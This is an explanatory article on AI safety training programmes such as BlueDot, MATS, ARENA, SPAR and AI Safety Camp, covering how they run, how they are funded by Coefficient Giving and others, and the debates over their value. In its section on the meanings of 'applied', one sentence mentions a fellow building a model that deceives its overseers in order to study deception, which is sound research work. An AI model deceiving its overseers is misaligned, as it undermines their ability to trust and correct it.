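# Training and preparation programmes for transformative AI: aims, funding and the dispute over their applied focus

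## What the programmes are and how people pass through them

Since 2018, a group of organisations, most of them non-profits, has run courses, research fellowships, workshops and founder incubators for people who want to help the world get safely through the arrival of very powerful AI. They all claim that more trained people and more new organisations make a safe outcome more likely. Critics reply that the training supplies AI companies with staff and products, that it teaches the wrong skills, or that nobody has shown it works. Much of the dispute is about how "applied" the training is, a word used in at least three senses.

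The programmes prepare people for what is usually called transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), defined it roughly as AI that brings on a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He was writing for Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of these programmes, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. His definition concerns what AI does to society and leaves open how the AI works. It is therefore wider than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do about everything a human mind can, because a system with large gaps in its abilities might still upend the economy. The bar is also very high, and software that makes offices somewhat more productive would not meet it. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy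 Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. The programmes do not use the term consistently. BlueDot Impact's *Intro to Transformative AI* was a five-day course with 20 places, but most of BlueDot's newcomers now start with a course on "AGI strategy".

Capacity-building, or field-building, is work that adds people, skills and organisations to a field instead of doing the field's research or policy work directly. The phrase comes from the wider non-profit world, where it covers almost any effort to make people and institutions better at their tasks. In AI safety it mostly means recruitment and training. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal describes her team's remit at Coefficient Giving as, roughly, increasing the amount of talent that goes into preventing catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic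 Risks Capacity Building* included a second aim, to help those people achieve their goals once they had joined the field.

A theory of change is an organisation's stated chain of steps from what it does to the result it wants. BlueDot Impact set out a typical one at its launch. It argued that many able people care about an important problem but hesitate to switch careers, and that more of them will switch if a course brings them together, has them study the field for some weeks and shows them the openings. Any of these steps can fail, but the most awkward possibility is that the participants would have switched anyway. In that case the course had little counterfactual impact (the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it).

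These programmes look for people who want to reduce the dangers of AI, and judge their success by whether those people go on to do so. An ordinary AI-skills course, by contrast, teaches people to use or build AI in whatever job they hold.

### A short history

In November 2017 Linda Linsefors went to a conference in London looking for AI safety researchers to work with. She left with a vague plan to rent a venue and invite people to try doing research together. She and a few volunteers organised everything over Facebook and video calls. By February they had 32 applications for a 12-person flat, so they booked a hostel. The first AI Safety Camp took place in Gran Canaria in April 2018. According to Linsefors and her co-author, the organisers accepted 25 people, four of whom could not come. The rest split into five teams, prepared online for about six weeks and then spent ten days on research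 topics they had proposed themselves. The camp cost €11,572.

The camp deliberately had no teachers. Few experts had time to train newcomers, so the newcomers would train one another and write for advice to senior researchers, who often replied slowly. The organisers wanted people who already thought AI was dangerous but lacked a way into the field, so they did not try to persuade anyone of the danger.

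Later programmes reintroduced teachers. In 2021, organisers in Cambridge ran reading groups called AGI Safety Fundamentals, which followed a set curriculum and each had a facilitator. The team behind them founded BlueDot Impact in 2022 solely to run courses. Students at Stanford started MATS in late 2021 to pair aspiring researchers with established ones. Student groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford then set up the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which offered 18 projects in its first round.

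By 2024 there were enough small programmes that Kairos, founded that year, began to bring them together. It took over SPAR and a mentoring scheme for students who run AI safety groups at universities. Open Philanthropy then gave Kairos responsibility for its funding of student organisers, and Kairos announced the merged scheme in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. Incubators also spread from 2024. Kairos (2026) lists Catalyze, Halcyon and BlueDot's incubator among those now running, and plans to open its own, Kairos Labs, in early 2027.

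The programmes have grown steeply since then. SPAR had 309 mentees on 80 projects in autumn 2025, and Kairos expected well over 500 for its latest round in 2026, from 6,000 applications. Pathfinder grew from 15 student organisers a semester to more than 100. MATS called its summer 2026 round, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest to date, and counted 631 alumni by its latest call for applications. BlueDot says it has trained over 10,000 people since 2022, and in one place gives the figure as 12,000. Adding these figures together would not give the size of the field, because the same person may well have gone through BlueDot, SPAR and MATS, and a 25-hour course counts the same as a year of research.

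### How each kind of programme runs

The most accessible programme is BlueDot Impact's introductory course, *AGI Strategy*, which is free, online and 25 hours long. Participants take it over five days or five weeks. Each of the five units consists of three hours of reading and writing alone, then a two-hour video call with a facilitator and about eight other participants. They discuss how soon AGI might arrive, what could go wrong, what would have to go right, and what companies and governments have incentives to do about it. People apply for a place, though BlueDot says it does not care about their CVs and looks for drive and "a bias toward action". Recent groups have included teachers, lawyers and doctors. Participants can then take courses in technical AI safety, AI governance or biosecurity.

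Engineering bootcamps sit one step further in. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a full-time programme in London of four to five weeks in which participants write code in pairs. Its eighth round, in May and June 2026, followed this order:

- an optional week on neural networks, which all but two participants took;
- a week on transformers, the design behind current language models, and on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which computations inside a model produce its behaviour;
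- a week on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards;
- a week on evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do and is inclined to do;
- a week on a project of the participants' own.

Almost all of this would be equally useful for capabilities work, the field's term for making AI more powerful rather than safer. ARENA acknowledges that it teaches "skills applicable to both" safety and general AI development. Its two main selection criteria are technical aptitude and how likely an applicant is to go into safety instead of general AI development. The curriculum therefore does little to steer people towards safety, and ARENA has to rely mostly on admissions for that. ML4Good (2026) offers a shorter programme, an eight-day residential bootcamp with all costs paid and separate tracks for technical and governance work.

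A research fellowship is a selective programme of weeks or months in which participants do supervised work, usually on a stipend. The best known is MATS, whose initials now stand for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, applicants first choose among seven broad tracks, which include Empirical, Theory and Biosecurity. Those who advance then apply to individual streams, each led by one or more mentors with a research agenda. The mentors rank the applicants, the applicants rank the streams, and a matching process combines the rankings into a single offer. MATS compares this to applying to PhD supervisors, which seems right, and as in a PhD, the mentors' interests largely determine what the next generation of researchers works on.

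Fellows in the MATS round that starts in January 2027 will work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. They receive $1,600 a week, housing, travel and weekday meals. Those in technical streams can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. A mentor meets each fellow for at least an hour a week, and a research manager on the MATS staff keeps the project moving. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan halfway through, and they present their results at a symposium at the end.

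The streams within this structure differ a good deal. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page describes one in which researchers at Anthropic pitch projects, and fellows try some out for about a week and are then assigned to projects based on their preferences. In another, fellows join the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that wants people with a strong mathematical background for theoretical work on explaining neural networks. A third builds on *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over the coming years.

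Twelve weeks is a short time to finish a piece of research, so MATS also runs an extension of six to twelve months. Fellows need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement, and about 80% of those who apply get in. The terms were less generous in 2024, when the extension lasted four months, applicants had to find their own funding, and MATS accepted 36 of the 50 who applied.

SPAR is for people who cannot leave a job or a degree for three months. It is remote, takes 5 to 20 hours a week for three months, and pairs each participant with a mentor's project. It does not require research experience. AI Safety Camp has also moved online. Its eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026, and AI Safety Camp (2025) invited people to join teams on projects it had already selected. A year of a PhD or a previous research programme is enough to qualify as a project lead, but leads must put in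 at least ten hours a week and pick their own team members. Pathfinder works at an earlier stage, with the students who run university groups. It gives them an experienced organiser as a mentor and pays for what their groups need, including compute and pizza.

Separate programmes serve people who want to work in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows in American policy offices, the Talos Network does much the same in Europe, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) hosts research fellows. Cambridge ERA:AI runs a paid ten-week programme in Cambridge with tracks in governance, technical governance and technical safety.

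Finally, founder incubators help people find a co-founder, an idea and initial funding for a new organisation. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* page, for instance, advertises five days in San Francisco for two friends to find out whether they would make good co-founders.

### One route from first course to first job

Suppose Ruth, a software engineer, has read some essays on AI risk and wonders whether she could work on it. The calendar of recent rounds shows what she could expect.

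In the autumn of 2025 she takes BlueDot's introductory course in the evenings, then the six-week technical one. Getting in is the easier part. The course is also a chance to be noticed, since BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* page says staff will look for promising participants and introduce them to hiring managers and people who run fellowships.

By 14 January she has applied to SPAR. She may apply to many projects, and her choice greatly affects how much competition she faces. In autumn 2025, applications per project ranged from five to 249. A mentor takes her on, and she does research alongside her job from mid-February to mid-May. Competition is stronger in the latest round, which has roughly one place for every twelve applications.

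Meanwhile, Ruth applies to ARENA, takes a coding test in late March and has an interview in April. This is the most selective step for which there are good figures, with 571 applications and 27 people starting. ARENA reports 30 offers in one place and 35 in another; the second figure fits its statement that eight of those selected could not attend. Ruth gets in and has to take five weeks off work or resign.

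MATS opens applications in August 2026, and Ruth may not use a language model to write hers. Selection has two stages, which may include work tests and interviews, and she gets a decision in November. The fellowship runs from January to April 2027. If she gets the extension, it ends between October 2027 and April 2028. If every application succeeds at the first attempt, the whole path takes her two to two and a half years.

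Ruth then needs a job, and the programmes can only recommend her for one. She may apply to a non-profit, a government institute or a frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Each has its own hiring process. When MATS surveyed participants in its 2024 extension, most of the 16 who answered worried about their technical readiness, and some cited top laboratories' demand for three to five years of engineering experience. Ruth's years as an engineer would help her more than another fellowship. MATS also acknowledged that there were fewer safety posts than people who wanted them.

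Real careers are often less orderly than Ruth's, with people skipping steps, repeating them or taking them in a different order. For example, eight of the 26 people who finished ARENA's 2026 round had come from AI safety work or another fellowship. Some people also move much faster. Kairos used to estimate that its best participants needed one to three years before they did useful work, and now estimates five to nine months. This is Kairos's judgement of its own most promising participants (for SPAR, perhaps the top tenth), so it doesn't show how long the average applicant would need. It does suggest that two years of preparation is longer than some people need, and that some employers and funders will hire or support people well before they have completed every programme.

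### Three meanings of "applied"

People who call the programmes applied, in praise or complaint, may have any of three contrasts in mind.

In one sense, "applied" means experimental rather than theoretical. ARENA's participants build and train models and measure what they do. MATS has separate Empirical and Theory tracks. A fellow on the Empirical track might build a model that deceives its overseers in order to study how the deception arises. The first AI Safety Camp allowed both kinds of work, and its list of topics began with agent foundations, the mathematical study of what a goal-directed reasoner is. People who think experiments on today's models will reveal little about much more powerful ones will object to applied training in this sense, however well the programme teaches it.

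Programmes also differ in how far they aim to place people in jobs or to give them understanding. BlueDot has moved towards job placement. At its launch it wanted participants to engage "deeply and critically" with the literature, and it presented careers as something they could then explore. It now says that it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course", and its front page leads with building a career in AI safety fast. An organisation with that aim will naturally track its placement rate, the share of former participants who hold the kind of job it has in mind. A participant who studies the arguments for five weeks and concludes that they are wrong has learned something, but that does not raise the placement rate.

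The third contrast is between starting organisations and doing research. MATS opened a Founding & Field-Building track in autumn 2026, and incubators do little besides help people start organisations. These organisations range from charities that run workshops to companies with investors and a product to sell, and the two kinds face quite different pressures.

The three do not always occur together. BlueDot's introductory course consists of reading and discussion, with no experiments, but its purpose is to move people into jobs. A MATS fellow who spends three months on mathematics at the Alignment Research Center is doing theory in a programme that exists to produce working researchers. A founder could set up an institute for pure theory. An argument against training people to run experiments therefore does not apply to the introductory course, and evidence that fellows find jobs does not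 show whether founders build anything useful.

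## Who pays for the programmes

Participants pay little or nothing, so donors cover the costs. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor. Its capacity-building team, which has 11 staff, gave away over $150 million in 2025. The team's largest grantees include MATS, BlueDot, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley.

### One fortune

Coefficient mostly gives away other people's money. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, and his shares in it fund most of the grants described here. Coefficient has been looking for other donors, and changed its name partly to signal this. In a letter on its work in 2025, it reported directing over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more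 than twice the previous year's amount. It gave around $1 billion in total, so about four-fifths still came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an online digest for people who seek or give grants, estimates what eleven funders spend on all AI safety work, including research and policy. Its figures for 2025 add up to about $550 million, of which Coefficient gave $400 million, or nearly three-quarters. Many of the numbers are best guesses, some money is counted twice, and Coefficient's figure covers only the grants it has published.

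The *Bulletin* forecasts that in 2026 Coefficient will give $1 billion and all other funders together nearly $800 million, which would reduce Coefficient's share to a little over half. That forecast depends heavily on two uncertain figures. One is $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, calculated by doubling a half-year total. The other is $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which is listed as giving nothing in 2025.

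The smaller funders are also less separate than they look, since at least three of them get some of their money from the couple who fund Coefficient. Coefficient pays BlueDot, which started making its own grants in 2026, and Kairos, which passes money on to student organisers. Lightcone Commons, a fund announced in 2026, draws on Moskovitz as well as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

### How Coefficient makes a grant

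According to *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, which lists Coefficient Giving's open call, individuals and organisations may apply for funding for full-time or part-time projects, and most should hear within three months. A staff member, called the investigator, looks into each proposal, does most of the judging and recommends proposals for conditional approval. Coefficient says this stage often takes one to two weeks and rarely requires anything more from the applicant. Occasionally colleagues want a narrower project or money for an extra hire, and the investigator goes back to the applicant. The grants team then checks the legal details, and Coefficient formally recommends the grant to an outside funding partner, usually Good Ventures.

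Many grants do not start with an application. In a recruitment post of May 2026, Coefficient Giving said its AI teams also renew past grants, with a special interest in expanding the best performers, and create new grantees. For a new grantee, staff decide what the field lacks, recruit a founder and help set up the organisation. They have moved towards this kind of work as they have come to expect powerful AI sooner, and they closed an open call to make time for it.

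### How the grants have grown

The funder has published entries for many of its grants. A typical one, Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024), lists the recipient, date and amount, and briefly describes the programme. Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, kept similar entries, and copies of others survive on the reference site Longterm Wiki, such as *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)*.

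| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | June 2023 | £300,000 | General support | Longterm Wiki |
| BlueDot | August 2024 | $2,468,511 | Two years' general support | Longterm Wiki |
| BlueDot | 2025 | $25,649,888 | Three years' general support | Good Ventures |
| Kairos | 2024 or 2025 | $886,285 | Advising, workshops and mentoring | Open Philanthropy |
| Kairos | 2026 | $50 million | Two years' funding | Kairos |
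| MATS | Late 2022 | $1,538,000 | Third round | Open Philanthropy |
| MATS | 2023 | $1,240,840 | Fourth round | Open Philanthropy |
| MATS | November 2023 | $2,641,368 | Support through a partner organisation | Good Ventures |
| MATS | Late 2023 | $732,631 | Winter 2023–24 round | Open Philanthropy |
| MATS | May 2024 | $2,381,609 | Sixth and seventh rounds | Good Ventures |
| MATS | June 2024 | $3,382,029 | Sixth and seventh rounds | Good Ventures |
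| MATS | December 2024 | $660,000 | Research costs | Good Ventures |
| MATS | March 2025 | $2,321,550 | Extensions of fellows' projects | Good Ventures |

The listed grants to MATS add up to $14.9 million over about two and a half years, but the true total is higher because the entries mention at least two other grants. MATS's funding grew fairly steadily from round to round, while funding for BlueDot and Kairos grew in jumps. BlueDot's rose from about $1.2 million a year under its 2024 grant to $8.5 million a year under the next. The entries for 2023 and 2024 describe BlueDot as running online courses to help people increase the impact of their careers, but by 2025 they describe its mission as building the workforce for transformative AI.

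BlueDot Impact now claims to have raised $71 million, on *Incubator Week*, the page for its founders' programme, but does not name the donors. BlueDot's three grants in the table total about $28.5 million, leaving some $42 million unexplained. Coefficient may well have given a good part of that too, since it counts BlueDot among its biggest grantees, but the public entries do not show whether it did.

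Kairos openly states that the $50 million all comes from Coefficient, and it thanked Coefficient's capacity-building team for "substantially shaping the strategy underlying our new plans". The advice may be excellent, but the funder best placed to notice flaws in the strategy also helped to write it.

### What the money buys

Paying participants to work full time is expensive. Under the terms for January 2027, a MATS fellow receives a $19,200 stipend over 12 weeks. A fellow in a technical stream who used the whole computing allowance would spend about $44,000 more, bringing the total to roughly $63,000, not including housing, flights, meals and the salaries of research managers. Few fellows may need that much computing, but stipends alone for a round of 120 would cost $2.3 million, nearly twice the 2023 grant for MATS's whole fourth round.

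AI Safety Camp is one of the cheaper programmes. Its first edition, in 2018, cost about €550 for each of its 21 participants. For the tenth edition, it published two budgets. The larger, of $313,000, covered three organisers for six months and $185,000 in stipends, at $1,500 per project lead and $1,000 per team member. It was based on 160 participants, or just under $2,000 each. The smaller, of $58,000, covered two organisers for four months but no support for teams once their projects had started. With as many participants as the previous camp, that would be about $450 each.

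The funding figures for BlueDot and Kairos give only rough upper limits on the cost per place. If BlueDot had already spent all of its $71 million on the 10,000 people it says it has trained, each would have cost about $7,000. The real figure must be well below that, because its 2025 grant period has not ended and it gives some of its money away as grants. Kairos has $25 million a year. If each year it ran two rounds of SPAR with 500 people each, supported 100 student organisers a semester and continued to hold about one workshop a month, with 30 people at each, it would provide about 1,560 places at roughly $16,000 each. That figure is also too high, because the grant has to cover an incubator, a database of job candidates and a team for special projects.

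Kairos had 12 employees at the time of the announcement and wanted 18 by the end of the year. If all 18 earned $270,000, the top of the advertised range, salaries would use only a fifth of its annual budget. Kairos now plans to stop limiting spending on items such as computing in SPAR, and to hire research managers to support its less experienced mentors.

These figures show how little it would have cost to keep the cheapest programme running. They are not enough to judge which programme is better value, because a full-time fellow with a mentor gets something quite different from a person who spends ten hours a week on a volunteer's project.

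### The camp that went without

AI Safety Camp had several funders in its early years, and some of the grants came from the fortune of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the camp froze $255,000 in case creditors claimed it back. In June 2023 it froze a year's pay for three staff. The operations coordinator left, and Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen ran the ninth edition as volunteers. They had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances, but could spend it only on stipends. AI Safety Camp published an appeal under a heading that said this might be the last camp. It reported 130 participants on 26 projects, a donation of €5,000, and offers of $7,000 that would lapse unless the total reached $28,000.

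The clearest public refusal came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects. Oliver Habryka, who assessed the camp for the fund, said he had looked at the project leads and the teams they would form. He was unexcited by almost all of them and thought them markedly worse than in earlier years. He considered paying for the few he liked, but there were too few of them. He still thought the fund had been right to support earlier camps. It was reasonable to judge the camp by its project leads because it had recently made them more important to its design.

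Linsefors replied that critics were comparing the camp with MATS, which looks for the best people and gives them the best mentors. She argued that there are not enough famous mentors and that no selection process finds everyone worth training. The camp therefore accepts unknown project leads and asks them for a plan, a theory of change and a share of the work. She believes the solution to AI safety may be something no one has thought of yet, in which case a funder's taste in research is a poor guide to which projects to support. Some people have gone on from the camp to MATS, which she took as evidence that the camp finds talented people whom MATS misses at first.

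The two sides cited different kinds of evidence. One sceptic counted only two papers from camp projects since 2022. Linsefors answered that most of the value lies in what people do afterwards. Arb Research had also assessed the camp, and its preliminary estimate was one new safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 spent. That would be cheap compared with a MATS place, but the camp paid for the assessment, which relied heavily on former participants' reports and covered earlier camps as well as the ones Habryka doubted.

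Open Philanthropy never funded the camp, and the organisers offered three explanations. First, the camp didn't fit the funder's schemes, which favoured university courses and young people selected for exceptional talent, so they sent only one short application, in early 2023, to replace the frozen FTX money. Second, they had heard that another organisation had to choose research topics the funder's staff liked, and they were unwilling to do the same. Third, Ellen had sharply criticised Open Philanthropy in public for supporting AI companies. The head of the funder's capacity-building team later said that the organisers' involvement in protests had not affected the decision but did not say what had, so the organisers' suspicions remain unconfirmed.

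The number of people who had to turn the camp down matters more. According to the camp, a single evaluator had assessed it for both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. He was too busy to look again and guessed that he would not be very interested. Other donors then had to decide how to interpret the lack of funding, and one commenter on the appeal thought there was a more than 30 per cent chance that funders had some good reason for it. That is a sensible guess for an outsider, but if enough outsiders make it, one evaluator's lack of interest can be mistaken for the view of the whole field.

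AI Safety Camp survived, and when it sought funding for its eleventh edition it presented itself to donors as a place for approaches other programmes neglect, including research on whether advanced AI can be controlled at all and campaigns to slow it down. For the twelfth, Linsefors and her colleagues sought $126,000 for basic running costs and up to $180,000 to plan ahead and hire another organiser. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match donations until the end of March 2026, with up to $50,000 in matching funds still available.

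### Smaller funds and governments

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million in 2025 through 89 grants for AI safety and related causes. It recruits people with some experience of the field to assess applications for a month or two. Tallinn favours restricting AI through measures such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches, so he will support work that some other donors avoid. The *Bulletin* predicts that his fund will give slightly less in 2026, while Coefficient will more than double its giving.

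The Long-Term Future Fund, which has closed, was never fully independent of Open Philanthropy. In 2023, EA Funds, which ran the fund, set out to rely less on Open Philanthropy, which supported the change by giving two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million. The fund's chair at the time, Asya Bergal, also worked at Open Philanthropy. In 2026 the fund's managers decided to step back. They explained in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that donors had trusted them personally, so it was better to close the fund than hand it to others.

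Its replacement has a full-time team and usually makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. A grant of that size would cover a cheap edition of AI Safety Camp but not one round of MATS. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. Small donors who wanted an expert to choose grants for them have therefore lost two of the usual funds.

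Governments provide little visible funding for these programmes. Britain's AI Security Institute makes large grants, but for research rather than training, and none of the *Bulletin*'s eleven funders is a public body.

### Fortunes made in AI

A good deal of planning now assumes that much more money is coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, those pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion, or nearly 38 years of Coefficient's AI giving at its 2026 rate. Other employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic has promised to match them. When EA Funds announced its new fund, it called the arrival of this money a bet. The money is uncertain because the pledges are not legally binding, they may go to other causes, and the shares have to be sold first. FTX's promised funding fell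 through after some people had left jobs because of it.

The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. It has announced $130 million in grants and plans to give $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. Its work on what it calls AI resilience, led by the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. The list does not include training, although a programme for safety researchers could plausibly fit under model safety.

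Many of these programmes teach people to judge AI companies. BlueDot's first course examines the companies' incentives, governance fellows write proposals to regulate them, and some AI Safety Camp teams want to stop them. If the donors' wealth consists of Anthropic shares, a successful campaign against frontier development would reduce the wealth that funded it. This conflict of interest can matter even if donors give no instructions. Critics expect the money to flow towards technical research done inside or alongside the companies, based on the assumption that advanced AI can be made safe if enough talented people work on it. People who reject that assumption and want development halted would have fewer and fewer places to apply.

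One answer is that having many new donors would be healthier than relying on one established donor. Coefficient has asked for more independent funders, and has estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors do two to five times as much good per dollar as the marginal projects Good Ventures funds. This is partly because a private foundation cannot legally support political campaigns and can do little to support lobbying, whereas an engineer who has sold shares can pay for both. Others who share the worry about Anthropic money want donors to shift it from technical research to political advocacy.

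These replies are fair, but they address the number of donors and the choice of projects, not the donors' shared financial interest. A thousand Anthropic employees would disagree about many things and still all hold Anthropic shares. Coefficient's record is not reassuring on this point either. As Open Philanthropy, it made a grant to OpenAI that a commenter on the recruitment post called "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". The commenter wanted public reflection on what had gone wrong.

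### More money than people to give it away

Coefficient says it is short of grantmakers, not money. In the recruitment post, it told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hires one person fewer, most of that money goes unspent for another year. Coefficient often hires fewer people in a round than it wanted, and it had extended the deadline for this one because too few people applied. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker there, has estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants.

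A commenter who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. He said he could name five organisations, including MATS, that could each use another $10 million. He argued that if it is easy to see that such groups deserve more money, Coefficient could fund them, and if it is hard, the Survival and Flourishing Fund should not be letting temporary staff make that judgement.

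Coefficient replied that a good group might still be short of money for several reasons. The group might be looking for other funders, or its next project might do some good but less than the alternatives. Coefficient might have funded the group recently and not have time to investigate a new request every few months, or the group's request might be waiting in a queue. Responding to applications is much quicker than working out what the field lacks and finding someone to build it, and Coefficient wants its new staff to do the slower work.

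The first two reasons concern the grantees, but in the other two Coefficient in effect admits that it lacks the time for checking. Its capacity-building team already gives away about $14 million per member of staff each year. When a funder has plenty of money and few investigators, it can save effort by making fewer, larger and longer grants to organisations it already knows, and the recent awards to BlueDot and Kairos look like examples of this. It can also let grantees choose the smaller recipients. BlueDot, for example, promises founders a decision on up to $200,000 within two weeks. Coefficient's staff have argued that quality held up when its technical safety team, a separate group, expanded from $40 million to over $140 million in a year, which is encouraging, although the team was assessing its own grants.

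More grantmakers would help only if they were willing to disagree with existing ones. Hazell held a GovAI fellowship and received a career grant from Coefficient, and his colleague Catherine Brewer went through two fellowships before joining. They know the programmes first-hand, which is useful, but they also have personal reasons to think well of them. In its reply, Coefficient named Hazell and Brewer among four people it had hired with little experience, to show that recent graduates could do the job. Another commenter pointed out that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford.

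## The case for training more people

In March 2026 Asya Bergal argued that many people about to take research or policy jobs in AI safety would do more good by helping to bring new people into the field. She was thinking of the next people that organisations such as Redwood Research, METR, GovAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams would hire. Many of them, she wrote, could found an organisation that does this work, or join one early enough to shape its strategy. The recommendation is surprising from a funder of these programmes, since many participants join them to get those research and policy jobs.

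Bergal's argument starts from what the field calls the multiplier effect. Suppose you could do some direct work (the research or policy work itself) or spend the same time persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their life. Your friend would achieve far more over a career than you would have in that time, and if you then returned to your own work, the two of you would achieve almost twice what you would have alone. Bergal calls this the naive case and says it depends on how good your own work would have been and how easily you can persuade people as able as you are.

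### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, Elena, a safety researcher, takes a year off from research to run a course, so the field loses a year of her work. The gain, in years of her work, is the number of participants who enter the field, times the chance that each would have stayed out without the course, times their output relative to hers, times the years they work.

| People who enter | Chance the course made the difference | Output compared with Elena's | Years they work | Gain, in years of Elena's work |
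|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 20 | 4 |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 20 | 2 |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 20% | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 20% | 5% | 3 | 0.3 |

The top row shows Bergal's simple case, in which the course looks well worth Elena's time. It looks less worthwhile if the recruit would probably have joined anyway, and even less so if the recruit is also only half as productive as Elena. If the recruit also has only three useful years, Elena should have done her own work instead. Bringing in ten such people makes the course worthwhile again, unless Elena is so exceptional that each of them produces a twentieth of what she does.

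If the recruits are as good as Elena, the value of her own work does not affect the result, because doubling the value of her research also doubles the value of theirs. Her own work counts against running the course only to the extent that she is better than the people she can attract, which matters a great deal for a few outstanding researchers and much less for everyone else. So for most people, the result depends on how many able recruits they can bring in who would otherwise have stayed away, and on how much time those recruits will have to work. Bergal at first sets aside her premise about one's own work and gives evidence that people can be persuaded.

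The table leaves out what the recruits would have done instead. A commenter on Bergal's post asked why someone who has spent a decade feeding the homeless should switch to AI safety. Others answered that the field also needs managers, recruiters and writers, and one said that two doctors from public health now do exceptional work on AI risk. A stricter calculation would subtract the good those doctors would have done in public health.

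The table also leaves out recruits who go on to recruit others, and one such recruit could be worth more than anything in it. Ryan Kidd was a physics PhD student in Queensland when he took part in the MATS pilot. While still a participant, he sent one of the organisers a document on how he would improve the programme, and the organisers invited him to join them. He has helped to lead MATS since late 2022.

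In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours makes a similar estimate for BlueDot. By its count, BlueDot had reached over 7,000 people, and close to 1,000 of them were working full time on AI safety. If the courses made each of those 1,000 only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot's seven staff would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. But the 10% is an assumption, and at 1% the total would be ten careers. If each lasted three years, the field would gain 30 years of work. Seven staff put in about that much over four years, so there would be roughly no net gain, even before counting the facilitators' time or BlueDot's grants.

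The multiplier argument is based only on time, so it leaves out the cost of grants. The $25.6 million that BlueDot received in 2025, for example, could have paid researchers' salaries instead. The best defence of leaving out money is Coefficient's claim that the field needs more people rather than more funding.

### What people said had influenced them

Bergal thinks two surveys by her team show that people's careers can be reliably influenced, despite the role of chance.

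The team ran the first survey between September and November 2020, when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy. According to Eli Rose, who worked on it and wrote up the results, 217 of the 242 people invited completed the survey, and they were paid $200 for about three hours of their time. The respondents worked on AI risk, biosecurity and similar problems, or hoped to. Many had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the time and money available.

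The differences in influence between the top few organisations, authors and groups and the rest were much smaller than the more than hundredfold gap Rose had thought plausible. When respondents could also credit individuals they had dealt with directly, roughly 40% of the credit went to organisations, 30% to those individuals, 15% to books and other writing, and 10% to local groups and discussion sites. The share given to individuals is some support for courses and workshops, where newcomers meet people who already do the work. However, four groups, at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, received about half of the credit given to groups.

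In 2023 the team ran a similar survey and asked people to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. Bergal reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation her team was funding. A selection from her longer list shows the kinds of programmes and organisations they named.

| Influence | Respondents who named it (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
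| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI and rationality | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research's bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

Few respondents named the training programmes. Six named MATS, and five named the online course that grew into BlueDot. The main reason is probably that the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when both programmes were new, and Bergal warns against treating the figures as a guide to what works now. Still, the headline figure of 60% is evidence for student groups, careers advice and conferences. It provides very little evidence about whether the expensive programmes, research fellowships and bootcamps, change anyone's career.

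The figure also needs discounting because it comes from a funder surveying the field it funds. Bergal acknowledges that her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do capacity-building, and that people may have thought of programmes the team supported because the team was asking. She says her team tries to correct for this when it uses the data. The 2020 survey had the same weakness. Open Philanthropy and its advisers picked people whose careers they expected to be especially valuable, and some advisers worked for organisations the survey asked about.

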